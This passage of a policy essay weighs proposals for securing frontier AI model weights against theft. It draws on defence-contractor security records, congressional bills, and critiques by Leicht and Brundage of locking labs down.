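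Other parts are looser. A developer would have 15 days to report a theft of weights, five times the 72 hours that contractors get. It would also certify its own compliance each year, with penalties for false statements. MORSECORP reported its score of 104 under a similar system. The framework says that self-assessment is not enough and calls for independent evaluators, perhaps assigned at random so that companies can't shop for lenient ones. Random assignment would fix a flaw in CMMC, which lets contractors choose their assessors. But the evaluators would mainly judge how much risk the models pose, while the company would test its own defences. Anthropic supports trials of tests run by government agencies "as the field matures", but the contractor record is a reason to start them earlier.

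OpenAI wants governments to require security from the companies that host models as well as those that develop them. This matters because a thief can take the weights from either. Pentagon contracts already pass their security duties down to subcontractors, but that doesn't give a small company the ability to fulfil them.

#### What Washington is doing

The proposals in Congress and the White House are more about dangerous models than stolen ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block a dangerous model. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released. A White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Auditors chosen and paid by the labs would have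 the same conflict of interest as CMMC's private assessors.

A bill by Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly would have the NSA look for weaknesses in advanced AI systems and write guidance against theft, sabotage and espionage, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*. The NSA's knowledge would be valuable, but guidance alone has a poor record, as when QinetiQ neglected Mandiant's advice.

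The record gives more support to sharing intelligence, since government agencies told QinetiQ, Boeing and Trenchant about losses the companies had missed. IAPS proposes that the NSA extend its partnership with industry to frontier labs and the data centres that hold their weights, to help detect threats. CSET also favours sharing intelligence and security expertise. Such sharing would be cheap, voluntary and quick to start.

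### The case against locking labs down

The most developed objection, in Leicht's AI policy essay *Locked Down*, accepts much of the case for security. Leicht expects governments to take control of frontier AI because the dangers are real and labs can offer only partial reassurance about theft and misuse, but worries that control will be concentrated in the intelligence agencies. Once they classify the important information, outsiders can't audit them, and the agencies can argue that only they know enough to be in charge. Leicht would rather spread the work among civilian agencies, Congress and outside evaluators, and protect whistleblowers, including those at companies doing defense work.

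The contractor record supports the worry about secrecy. Nearly everything the public knows about contractors' security comes from published audits, court cases, whistleblowers and leaks. Most of the fraud settlements began with whistleblowers. A lab employee who could discuss a problem only with cleared officials would have fewer people to turn to.

Leicht is somewhat too hopeful about outside evaluators. The best of them are experts in what models can do, not in keeping a foreign intelligence service out of a data centre. The NSA has much more experience of that, even though it lost its own tools. A reasonable division of work would be for intelligence agencies to warn and advise the labs while a civilian office inspects the labs and publishes what it safely can.

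Brundage observes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that letting fewer employees access the weights makes it harder for some of them to contribute, and that dividing up knowledge puts fewer people on each research problem. Securing the weights also leaves other things to protect, including algorithms, product plans and customer data, and it doesn't prevent distillation, which Brundage thinks is hard to stop without making the product less useful.

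Treating a whole lab like a classified site would have especially serious drawbacks. Security clearances normally go only to citizens, and the think tank MacroPolo estimated that about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China. Many could not get a clearance or would not wait for one. Some might take their knowledge to a foreign competitor, which would be a worse leak than the one the rule was meant to prevent. A lab on an isolated network also couldn't serve the public, so it would lose the revenue that pays for its security. Isolation can also make staff careless, as it did at the missile defense contractors that never scanned their classified workstations.

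*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that reaching RAND's highest security level could take five years of research and massive investment. Rules requiring that level immediately would in effect ban frontier models or push companies to falsely claim they had met it.

Most of these burdens come from applying the same restrictions to everything, and protecting weights doesn't require that. A lab could keep the weights on a few tightly controlled machines and let most employees use the model through an interface that never gives them a copy. Engineers who train models or study their internal workings would still need closer access, but they are a minority, and two-person approval would slow them down less than a clearance would. IAPS suggests a small pilot in which government and industry run a model under advanced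 security measures to learn whether the measures are workable and what they cost. A trial at one data centre would be a cheap way to avoid CMMC's mistake of setting requirements before anyone knew whether they were practical to check.
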